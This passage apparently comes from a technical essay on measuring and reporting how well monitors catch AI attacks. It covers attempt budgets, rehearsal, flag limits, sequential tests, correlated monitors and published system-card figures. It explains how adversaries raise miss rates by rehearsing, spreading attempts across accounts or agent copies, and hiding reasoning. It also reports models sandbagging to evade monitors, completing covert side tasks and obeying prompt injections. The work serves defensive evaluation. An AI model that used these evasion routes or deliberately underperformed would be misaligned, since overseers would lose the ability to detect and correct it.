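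The third check is to rerun the winning monitor and the winning attack on fresh goals, without changing either. In the earlier examples, the best monitor's detection rate would fall from 95.2% to about 90%, and the best attack's success rate would fall from 15.9% to about 10%. With 500 fresh goals and one attempt at each, the standard deviation of either result is about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of five points would be easy to see.

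The developer has to publish the result on the fresh goals even if it is disappointing. Choosing another monitor after that requires another set of fresh goals, unless a method like Thresholdout limited what the developer could learn from the first test.

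## When failed attempts are seen

A robustness curve counts only the attempts that get past the monitor. In deployment, each failed attempt also raises a flag, and the developer can respond by investigating the agent or closing the account. An adversary who makes 100 attempts in the running example will raise about 99 flags. A sceptic could fairly object that no competent developer would allow that many attempts, so the 63% chance of a miss at 100 attempts describes a situation that never arises.

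The objection holds for live attempts but not for rehearsals. An adversary who tries 300 independent candidates on a copy of a deterministic monitor has a 95% chance of finding one that will get past the live monitor, and the developer sees none of the failures. An adversary who can't rehearse and loses access at the first flag has a 1% chance of success, however many attempts it had planned. Between these extremes, the risk depends on how many flags the developer tolerates and how many accounts the adversary can use.

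### Flags tolerated and accounts

Suppose the developer closes an account at its kth flag, and the adversary stops once an attempt passes. Every attempt before the first pass raises a flag, so each account allows at most k attempts. With A accounts, the adversary has up to kA attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of success is 1 − 0.99^(kA).

| Flag that closes the account | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
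|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Third | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| Twentieth | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |

An attacker's total number of attempts is the number of accounts multiplied by the attempts each one allows, so a strict limit on flags per account achieves little if accounts are easy to get. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Its customers wanted to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models, not to get past a monitor, but the case shows how many accounts a well-funded group can obtain. If 20,000 accounts each make one independent attempt, a monitor that misses one attack in 10,000 has an 86% chance of missing at least one. The developer then has to recognise that the accounts belong together, for example from shared payment methods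 or coordinated timing, and apply the limit to the whole campaign.

An AI agent working inside a company usually can't open new accounts, but the company may run thousands of copies of it. If each copy has its own allowance of flags, together they have as many attempts as a network of accounts. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, though, so a confirmed attack by one is a reason for the company to restrict them all.

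Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a limit of this kind. In its auto mode, a monitor checks potentially harmful actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, three blocks in a row or 20 in one session stop the agent and bring in the user. If no user is available, the program ends. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, the monitor missed 5.7%. The chance that at least one attempt gets through depends on the limit as well as on this miss rate. If the rate applied independently to every attempt, that chance would be 16% over three attempts and 69% over 20.

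Flags can also deter an adversary from trying. Suppose the adversary gains G from a success and loses L when the monitor flags it, and the monitor misses an attempt with probability p. An attempt is worthwhile on average only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, so with a 1% miss rate the gain has to be more than 99 times the loss. If rehearsals have raised the miss rate for the attack to 10%, the gain only has to be more than 9 times the loss. Flags are a weaker deterrent to someone with a supply of disposable accounts, because L is then little more than the price of another account.

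### Why one flag rarely settles the matter

The obvious policy, ending access at the first flag, would shut down nearly every honest agent within a day. At a 1% false positive rate, an agent that takes 1,000 honest actions a day raises about 10 false flags, and its chance of raising none is about 1 in 23,000.

Claude Code's monitor has a false positive rate of only 0.4%, but if one flag were enough to end a session, a third of honest sessions would end within 100 checked actions. Anthropic gives this as the reason for letting the agent continue after a block. A false positive then leads to one retry, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

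A flag is weak evidence when attacks are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains this with a medical test that has the same error rates as the running example. The test detects 99% of people with a disease and gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1% of those who test positive are ill, because false positives greatly outnumber true ones.

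Axelsson then considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusive record, its false positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. Axelsson expects that such a low share would soon lead the security officer to ignore all alarms.

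A recent experiment suggests that people do stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected an agent's actions during a coding task. At one point, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful. A warning about three blocked actions in a row may also get more attention than a routine request. Still, a developer who relies on people to settle flags should measure how often those people are right.

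Companies that ban users at scale also ban some by mistake. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, receiving 398,000 appeals and reversing 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. For the previous half-year, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about 3%. These are not false positive rates, because most banned users never appealed and the bans did not all come from one monitor. But they show that a company that acts on suspicion needs a way to correct mistakes, which an adversary can also use.

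Tolerating a fixed number of flags only postpones the problem. At a 1% false positive rate, an honest agent reaches 20 flags after 2,000 actions on average, which is two days' work. The count also ignores how many actions produced the flags, although 20 flags in 50 actions are far more suspicious than 20 in 2,000. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* used simulations to compare *m*-strike policies, which act after a set number of signals, with other rules. A policy that calculated how long to wait before acting on a signal did better than both the *m*-strike policies and a standard Bayes policy.

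### Adding up evidence as it arrives

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses as evidence arrives one piece at a time. Here, the null hypothesis is that the agent is honest, and the alternative is that a certain share of its actions are attacks. After each action, the developer divides the probability of the monitor's verdict under the alternative by its probability under the null. The product of these ratios over all actions so far is the likelihood ratio. In Wald's test, the observer accepts the alternative when the likelihood ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts the null when it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps watching.

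Suppose the alternative is that each action has a 1% chance of being an attack. The monitor flags 99% of attacks and 1% of honest actions, so its flag rate under this alternative is

0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.98%,

compared with 1% for an honest agent. A flag therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.98. An action without a flag multiplies it by 0.9802/0.99, or about 0.990. Each flag nearly doubles the evidence against the agent, and about 69 unflagged actions cancel it.

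A developer who checks the ratio after every action seems to be repeating the mistake of the p-hacker who tests after every new participant. The likelihood ratio avoids the problem because its average does not grow while the agent is honest. Whatever its current value, the average factor for the next action is

0.01 × 1.98 + 0.99 × 0.9901 = 1.

An honest agent's likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and stops on reaching $1,000 still ends with at most $1 on average, so the chance of reaching $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. Likewise, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the developer watches it. This is Ville's inequality, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives its general form, in which evidence reaches 1/α with probability at most α if the null hypothesis is true.

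The inequality applies to a wider class of measures than likelihood ratios. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running series of e-values that keeps this property whenever the observer stops. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that this makes e-processes suitable for continuous monitoring, because the limit on false alarms holds whatever the reason for stopping.

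The limit applies to each agent separately, so a company that watches 10,000 honest agents with a threshold of 1,000 should expect up to ten of them to cross it eventually. A Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to account for the number of agents. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a threshold below 1/α can give the same protection if the number of observations has a known maximum and the developer can calculate the relevant probabilities for an honest agent.

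### Eighteen attacks before the alarm

A limit on false alarms doesn't tell the developer how many attacks the agent will make before the test identifies it. To find out, take logarithms, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying. The unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the likelihood ratio by e, about 2.72. A flag adds ln 1.98, or 0.683 nats, and an unflagged action subtracts 0.00995. For an agent that makes one attack per 100 actions, the average gain per action is

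0.0198 × 0.683 − 0.9802 × 0.00995 ≈ 0.0038 nats.

A ratio of 1,000 is 6.9 nats, so the test needs about 1,830 actions to reach it. About 18 of these are attacks, and if they are independent, the chance that the monitor has missed at least one is about 17%. This is much lower than the 95% for an adversary who can make 300 attempts, but much higher than the 1% for one who loses access at the first flag.

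The result depends heavily on how often the agent attacks. The table assumes that the developer has set the test for the right frequency.

| Attacks | Flag rate | Actions needed | Attacks by then | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 actions | 10.8% | 42 | 4 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.98% | 1,830 | 18 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.10% | 147,000 | 147 | 77% |

Repeated attempts help the defender when they come close together. When attempts are rare, the flags they raise are hard to distinguish from the usual false alarms.

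The developer doesn't need to know the frequency in advance. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, so the developer can run the test for all three frequencies and average the ratios. The average is at least a third of the largest ratio, so its logarithm is lower by at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats. In the middle case, that delays the alarm by about 290 actions and three attacks.

A long honest record causes a larger delay. An honest agent's evidence falls by about 0.003 nats per action, so after 10,000 honest actions it stands near −30. If the agent then begins to attack once per 100 actions, the evidence has to regain those 30 nats before it can reach 6.9. That takes about 98 attacks, and the chance that the monitor misses at least one of them is 63%. The cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, never lets the ratio fall below 1 (0 nats), so a long honest record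 adds no delay. But its guarantee is weaker, because every honest agent will eventually trigger a false alarm, and the developer can control only how long that takes on average.

Using the suspicion scores instead of just counting flags can make the test much faster. Suppose that attack scores and honest scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the threshold midway between their averages. A score exactly at the threshold is equally likely to come from an attack or an honest action, while a score at the attack average is about 50,000 times as likely to come from an attack, yet both count as one flag. A test that uses the scores gains about 0.056 nats per action instead of 0.0038 and usually crosses 1,000 after one to three attacks. One extreme score can therefore sometimes be enough evidence on its own, though one flag rarely is. This calculation relies on the far ends of the bell curves,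 where developers have the least data, and an adversary who has rehearsed will not submit attacks with average scores.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) built a sequential test from such scores, though to predict task failures rather than detect attacks. A separate program scored the agent's work after each step. The method estimated from past runs how much more likely each sequence of scores was in failed runs than in successful ones, and it stopped a run when this ratio crossed a threshold. If the ratio were known exactly, no other e-process would accumulate evidence, measured in nats, faster on average. In tests with six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than the alternatives, including acting on the raw scores.

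Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold using a separate set of successful runs rather than Ville's inequality, because the learned ratio is only an estimate. They record the highest value the ratio reaches in each run and choose a threshold that few of these peaks exceed. Using the peaks accounts for the repeated checks. The method needs at least 59 successful runs to give 95% confidence that at most 5% of successful runs will trigger an alarm, and about 3,000 to lower that limit to 0.1%.

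This guarantee concerns false alarms, so an adversary can't break it by attacking in an unexpected way. It can fail if honest behaviour changes, for instance when the company gives its agents a new kind of task, because past runs no longer represent current ones. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many attacks get through before an alarm. If rehearsal gives each attack a 50% chance of passing, and an agent attacks once per 100 actions, the monitor flags 1.49% of its actions. A test of the monitor's verdicts, set for that rate, needs about 66 attacks to reach 1,000, and the monitor will have missed about 33 of them.

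### Correcting the threshold for the number of attempts

The developer can also make each attempt less likely to pass by lowering the threshold, as in the Bonferroni correction. The table shows what the developer gives up to keep the chance of any miss at or below 5% in the bell-curve version of the running example.

| Attempts allowed for | Miss rate needed | False positive rate | False flags per 1,000 honest actions |
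|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1% | 1% | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 19 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 8.7% | 87 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 22% | 223 |

The two averages are 4.65 standard deviations apart, so a threshold midway between them is 2.33 from each. Cutting the miss rate to 0.05% requires a threshold 3.29 standard deviations below the attack average, which is only 1.36 above the honest average. About 8.7% of honest scores are above that threshold. These figures assume bell curves, which real scores may not follow. If a few attacks get the same scores as ordinary honest work, no threshold will catch them without also flagging most honest work.

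Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code has the same tradeoff. A fast first stage flags 8.5% of honest actions and misses 1.8% of the synthetic attempts to send out data. A slower second stage reconsiders what the first one flagged. Together, the two stages flag only 0.4% of honest actions but miss 5.7% of the attempts. Over ten independent attempts, the second stage raises the chance of at least one miss from 17% to 44%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepts the higher miss rate because it aims to replace a mode with no checks, and it does not recommend the monitor as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes changes.

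Limiting attempts often takes much less review work than lowering the threshold to compensate for them. If the developer leaves the false positive rate at 1% and reviews an agent at every fifth flag, the adversary gets five attempts before the review, with a 4.9% chance of at least one miss. An honest agent with 1,000 actions a day needs about two reviews a day. Lowering the threshold enough to allow for 100 attempts gives about the same protection but produces 87 false flags a day.

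That comparison assumes that the reviewer always recognises the adversary. If the reviewer clears the adversary by mistake, the adversary gets five more attempts. When the reviewer recognises the adversary half the time, the chance that the monitor misses an attempt before the adversary loses access is 9.3%. If reviewers did no better than the testers who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, that chance would be 27%. Extra accounts also weaken the limit, since 20 accounts with five attempts each give the adversary 100 attempts again. A lower threshold protects against 100 attempts even if they come from 100 separate accounts.

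The two measures can also interfere with each other. At a false positive rate of 8.7%, a flag is weaker evidence of an attack, so the sequential test of flags needs about 135 attacks, instead of 18, to reach 1,000. The developer can avoid this by using the low threshold to block actions and the full scores to decide whether the agent is an adversary.

### Adding a second monitor

A second monitor can also lower the miss rate if the developer blocks every action that either monitor flags, because an attack then has to get past both. If each monitor misses 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.01%, and the chance of at least one miss over 100 attempts falls from 63% to 1%. The false positive rate only doubles, to about 2%. No change of threshold in the bell-curve example comes close to reducing misses this much for so small a rise in false positives.

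The benefit shrinks quickly if the monitors tend to miss the same attacks. Let φ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same attacks. When both have miss rate p, the chance that both miss an attack is

p² + φp(1 − p).

With p = 1%, the first term is 0.01%, and a correlation of 0.01 doubles the total. The table assumes false positives have the same correlation as misses.

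| Correlation (φ) | Attacks that both miss | Combined false positive rate | Chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1% |
| 0.24 | 0.25% | 1.75% | 22% |
| 0.39 | 0.40% | 1.60% | 33% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 63% |

The middle two correlations come from studies of language models used as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Two models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but would have been wrong together on fewer than one if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes, and that adding more models of this kind could never raise that number of effective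 votes above about 2.6.

Choosing a different model helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average correlation between different models was 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differed only in their random training seed. But neither a different model family nor a different prompt style removed the shared errors, and ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

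These figures are only a rough guide to monitors. Kohli's judges were wrong about 30% of the time on the main task, and the correlation could be higher or lower for monitors that miss 1% of attacks. If the correlation is 0.39, adding a second monitor is still better than lowering the first one's threshold. Lowering the threshold until the first monitor's false positive rate matched the pair's 1.6% would leave a 45% chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts, compared with 33% for the pair. The developer must decide whether that difference justifies running two monitors on every action.

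*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that less correlated errors do not necessarily overlap less. If the developer pairs the first monitor with one that misses 10% of attacks, and the correlation between their errors is only 0.2, about 0.7% of attacks will get past both. That is more than the 0.4% that would get past two good monitors with a correlation of 0.39. The evaluator should therefore run both monitors on the same attacks and count how many get past both, instead of multiplying their miss rates or comparing correlations. The count also has to cover the kinds of attack an adversary might choose, because two monitors that rarely fail together on average may both be weak against one kind.

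Two monitors may miss fewer of the same attacks if they read different material. Claude Code's monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning. Anthropic argues that this monitor complements one that reads the reasoning, because an agent may hide its intentions but still take an action that breaks a rule, or reveal its intentions in its reasoning while its actions look harmless. Anthropic does not report how many attacks would get past both monitors.

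## Writing and reading a robustness report

A developer who limits attempts, lowers the threshold and adds a second monitor may have made a successful attack very unlikely, but outsiders can judge this only from what the developer publishes. If the developer publishes only a detection rate, they don't know the number of attempts. People working in cryptography, login security and finance face the same problem and already report that number.

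### Cryptography, logins and finance

Cryptographers often proved only that a scheme becomes secure as its keys grow longer, which does not tell an engineer how long a key has to be. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) instead bounds the adversary's chance of success in terms of its computing time and number of queries.

Message tags give the simplest limit of this kind. A sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each message, and the receiver rejects any message with the wrong tag. If a t-bit tag looks random to anyone without the key, one guess is right with probability 1/2ᵗ. The probability that at least one of q guesses is right is at most about q/2ᵗ, which is the np bound with q as the attempt budget. For a 32-bit tag, the limit is 0.02% after a million guesses and 23% after a billion.

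Other limits rise faster than the number of queries. Many encryption schemes work on blocks of w bits, and their security limits contain a term of about q²/2^(w+1), where q is the number of blocks. With 64-bit blocks, this term reaches 50% after about 4 billion blocks, or 34 gigabytes of data. With 128-bit blocks, it is still negligible after the same number of blocks. An engineer can use the formula to decide when to change the key. A monitor's weaknesses do not come from a random draw with known odds, so nobody can derive such a formula for them, and an evaluator has to measure them.

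Login rules limit the number of attempts directly. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2017) allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. If the system assigns a random six-digit code, 100 different guesses have a 0.01% chance of including it. For fingerprints and other biometrics, the system may wrongly accept a stranger at most once in 1,000 attempts, and it must stop or slow down after five failures, or ten if it can also detect fakes. By the np bound, a stranger has at most a 0.5% or 1% chance of getting in within those attempts. The 2025 revision tightened the error rate to one in 10,000. These rates describe strangers who present their own fingers, so they don't cover someone who has prepared a copy of the owner's fingerprint.

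In finance, the search takes place on the developer's side. A fund may test hundreds of trading strategies on past prices and advertise the best one. The usual measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by the variability of returns. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, first calculate how good the best of N worthless strategies would look by luck:

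SR₀ = σ × [(1 − γ) z(1 − 1/N) + γ z(1 − 1/(eN))].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the strategies, z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then the confidence that the strategy's true ratio exceeds SR₀:

Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1) × SR²/4)],

where Φ(x) is the area of the bell curve below x, SR is the observed ratio per period and T is the number of periods. The skewness s and kurtosis k adjust for returns that do not follow a bell curve.

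In one example from finance, a trading strategy shows an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days. If it were the only strategy tried, the confidence that its true Sharpe ratio is above zero would be over 99.99%. But the researcher tried 100 strategies, and the best of 100 worthless ones would be expected to reach about 1.8. That lowers the confidence to 90%, short of the usual 95%. With 46 strategies, it would have been just over 95%. When a developer picks one monitor prompt out of 100, its detection rate needs the same kind of correction, which readers can make only if they know how many prompts were tried.

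### What AI developers publish

System cards, the safety reports developers release on new models, give their most detailed breakdowns by number of attempts for prompt injection. These figures show how often the model follows hidden instructions, sometimes with monitors or other safeguards switched on.

Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks these results down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, all 200 attempts in one coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A buyer who saw only the coding result would not have known that attempts could succeed when the model operated a computer.

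For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic gives the success rate across all attempts and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Each scenario corresponds to a goal. The last column of the table adds the equal-rate formula's prediction, calculated from the success rate. All rows are for the model with extended thinking.

| Setting and attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Equal-rate prediction |
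|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Coding, 200 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 (10%) | 30% |
| Computer use, 200 | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Computer use, 200 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 39% |
| Browser, 10 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |
| Browser, 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 | 0% |

Probes are monitors that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions, and auto mode adds the monitor that blocks dangerous actions.

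The formula predicts two to nine times too many broken scenarios because the successes cluster. In computer use without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same one of 14 scenarios. A reader who saw only the overall success rate of 0.54% might expect a determined attacker to succeed in most scenarios. Reporting only that 1 of 14 scenarios was broken would leave out that about one in 13 attempts there succeeded.

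The results are also imprecise because there are so few scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, one success in 14 would give an exact 95% interval from 0.2% to 34%, and 13 in 40 would give about 19% to 49%. The perfect browser result is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3% per ten-attempt campaign. Anthropic gives no intervals, no counts for each scenario and no false positive rate for the safeguards in these tests.

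Anthropic reports that the automated attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, in the same 40 scenarios, before it attacked Opus 5. The result therefore applies to an attacker that knew the exact task but had not practised on Opus 5 itself.

The safeguards behind a column can change too. In a comparison of the cards published in spring 2026, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser with safeguards and extended thinking. The July card gives 0.08% for the same model with auto mode. VentureBeat also warns that customers who use the model through Anthropic's API don't get those browser safeguards, so the 0.5% does not apply to them.

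Comparisons between companies are harder still. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for Astra within the same number of attempts. Opus 5 may well be the more robust model, but these two figures cannot establish by how much, because the companies tested differently. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks, while OpenAI used 1,810, drawn from a longer period. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards, while Anthropic tested its own models without additional ones. Even for the same older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's card reports 20.0% and OpenAI's reports 27.0%.

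Both companies stop at 15 attempts on this benchmark. The earlier benchmark went further, producing the Opus 4.5 figures of 4.7% at one attempt and 63% at 100, but Anthropic retired it because its newer models had nearly perfect scores. The new benchmark is still useful for ranking models, and Anthropic calls the later Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on it so far.

OpenAI's own prompt injection tests use the query as their unit. Astra withstood 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, a change that looks small when scores are near 100%. In spring, OpenAI's robustness score on attacks through connected services fell from 0.998 to 0.963, which VentureBeat notes OpenAI did not present as a regression. If the scores are success rates for independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts rose from 3%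 to 43%.

OpenAI publishes a robustness curve for one kind of test, though not under that name. In this test, automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. The curve shows the chance that the model withstands all n attempts, as a function of n.

According to VentureBeat's spring comparison, Google and Meta published less information that a buyer could use. Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no rate. Meta reported that its separate guardrails cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks, but it didn't break the results down by number of attempts.

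### Published detection rates for monitors

The Astra card also reports how often monitors caught the model when OpenAI instructed it to misbehave. Some monitors could read only the model's reasoning, and others could also read its actions.

| What Astra did | What OpenAI told it about the monitor | Monitor | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy system | Nothing | Reads reasoning only | 100% |
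| Deliberately failed questions about dangerous knowledge | To evade it | Reads reasoning only | Under 11% |
| Deliberately failed coding tasks | To evade it | Reads reasoning only | 0% |
| Deliberately failed coding tasks | To evade it | First layer of the production monitor | 2.1% |

OpenAI could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 100% or zero, depending on the test. It deserves credit for publishing the low figures and concludes that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. It gives 95% intervals for those tests, but no results by number of attempts. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they assume independent trials and OpenAI ran each question or task three times.

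For many other monitoring tests, OpenAI multiplies the share of misbehaviour caught by the share of honest cases cleared to get a single score. A monitor that catches 99% and clears 90% scores the same as one that catches 90% and clears 99%, although the second misses ten times as many attacks.

A count of flags is even harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra behaves better. But it also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour, so the monitor would raise fewer flags for Astra even if it behaved no better. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs cases in which the misbehaviour is already known. According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents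 and simulated attacks, and also uses audits of current traffic and red-teaming.

A rate can also support opposite conclusions when nobody states the number of attempts. In Anthropic's SHADE-Arena tests, Opus 4.6 completed a suspicious side task without being flagged by a monitor 18% of the time. VentureBeat treats this as a warning that the model can evade its maker's monitor. Anthropic used the same figure to argue that a model with hidden goals would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". Suppose the monitor flags every unsuccessful attempt and attempts are independent. Over ten attempts, the model would almost certainly be flagged at least once, but it would also have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first flag ended its access, its chance of success would fall to 18%. Which conclusion matters depends on what happens after a flag, which the 18% figure doesn't measure.

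### A template and an invented example

A report without these gaps can fit on a page or two. The entries below describe an invented monitor that reviews a coding agent's work.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Version 3 at its deployed threshold; reads actions but not reasoning |
| Goals | 400 new goals, half data theft and half sabotage |
| Attempt | One complete task, however many actions it takes |
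| Success | No flag during the task, and the harm occurs in an isolated test environment |
| False positive rate | 1.0% of honest tasks (100 of 10,000; interval 0.8% to 1.2%) |
| Adversary's knowledge | A general description of the monitor, except in the rehearsal test |
| Developer's search | 36 prompts on three models, compared on other goals; one final test |
| Red team's search | Two teams, four weeks and 20 attack styles; methods frozen before the test |
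| Judge error | No false successes in 59 harmless campaigns; missed 2 of 60 known successes |
| Live limit | The third flag closes the account |

The results cover three adversaries. The first has 200 of the goals and the other two have 100 each.

| Adversary | Live attempts | Chance of at least one miss | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1 | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.5% | Tested |
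| No feedback | 10 | 7.0% | 5% to 10% | Tested |
| No feedback | 100 | 22% | 16% to 28% | Tested |
| No feedback | 1,000 | 37% | 28% to 46% | Extrapolated |
| No feedback | 10,000 | 50% | 36% to 63% | Extrapolated |
| Sees "pass" or "block" | 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% | Tested |
| Up to 300 rehearsals on an exact copy | 1 | 24% | 16% to 34% | Tested |

The developer could advertise this monitor as detecting 99% of attacks, and the first row would support that claim. The last row also describes a single live attempt, but the adversary has practised, and the monitor stops only 76% of attacks. A company that has to assume its monitor could leak should base its plans on the last row.

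The first five rows match the graded monitor from the section on robustness curves. The evaluator drew 100 independent attempts at each goal and used a fitted distribution for the two rows for more than 100 attempts. The intervals in those two rows do not allow for the possibility that the distribution is wrong. On a graph, the evaluator could draw this part of the curve as a dashed line.

A reader can use the live limit to find the relevant part of the curve. An adversary with one account gets at most three attempts, which gives it a 2.7% chance of success without feedback. With ten accounts and 30 attempts, the chance is about 13%. The limit does not reduce the 24% in the last row, because that adversary needs only one live attempt.

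The reported judge error affects how far readers can trust the results. The judge recorded no false successes in 59 harmless campaigns, but its false success rate could still be as high as 5% per campaign, so a few points of the 22% could come from the judge. The judge also missed 2 of 60 successes, which could make the 22% too low. An evaluator who wants to claim a miss chance below 1% would need to test the judge on many more campaigns.

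The number of attempts is not always the best measure of an attacker's effort. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, plot failure against the share of the material an attacker controls, because a single rate does not show whether failure is gradual or sudden. Someone evaluating a monitor could also report the computing time or working hours each attempt took.

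### What a reader may conclude from "99% detected"

Few published claims come with this much detail. From the sentence "our monitor detects 99% of attacks", a reader may conclude the following:

- In some test, the monitor flagged about 99% of the cases that the tester counted as attacks.
- If each attempt by the adversary has the same 1% chance of passing as the test cases, the chance of any miss in n attempts is at most n%. For five attempts, that is 5%.
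- If the attempts are also independent and share one goal, the chance of a miss within 100 attempts lies between 1% and 63%.

The last two conclusions rest on assumptions that the sentence does not support. It also omits how many honest cases the monitor flagged and how many monitors the developer tried. A larger test gives a more precise estimate of the detection rate. If the monitor caught 99 of 100 attacks, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 94.6% to 99.97%. If it caught 9,900 of 10,000 independently drawn attacks, the interval runs from 98.8% to 99.2%.

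The most useful thing a reader can request from the developer is the number of attempts and misses at each goal. Anyone can use these counts to calculate the detection rate, the curve up to the tested budget and an interval for each point. The false positive rate is the next most useful thing to request.

### Objections to publishing curves

In automated tests, developers often already make the attempts needed for a curve. Anthropic's coding test took 8,000 attempts for each version of the model and safeguards. A table of successes in each of the 40 scenarios would turn the two published figures into a full curve up to 200 attempts, without further testing. A developer with less money can make ten attempts at each of 200 goals and publish a curve that stops at ten. Expense is a more serious problem for tests by people. One outside firm spent about 100 hours testing Opus 5's safeguards against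 misuse for cyberattacks, and another spent about 16. Neither could have run thousands of campaigns in that time. For such tests, it is enough to report the number of campaigns, the hours spent and the number of successes.

Publishing these curves might also help attackers. Someone who learns that a monitor fails at 22% of goals within 100 attempts knows roughly how much effort to expect, and a curve for each category of attack would show where to direct it. The overall curve helps them little, because it does not show which attacks pass, and an adversary with a few accounts can estimate the miss rate by trying. Results by category are more sensitive. A developer could share them in confidence with customers, regulators or outside evaluators, and publish them once it has fixed the weakness. Cryptographers can publish everything except the key because their security does not depend on hiding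 the method. A monitor has no such guarantee, so it is reasonable to keep some of its weak points secret. Hiding the number of attempts in the test protects much less, and buyers cannot interpret the result without that number.

A third objection is that real adversaries make few attempts. Anthropic makes this point about its own tests, in which the attacker knows the scenarios and gets many tries. Real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and each repeated attempt makes it more likely that someone notices. If so, the left end of the curve is the relevant part, and a developer can say that and explain why. It might, for example, limit flags across all of an adversary's accounts. The objection doesn't apply to rehearsals, though, and one live attack can also reach many targets. Anthropic notes that an instruction hidden on a public webpage can compromise any agent that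 reads it. If 1,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect to compromise two of them with one attack.

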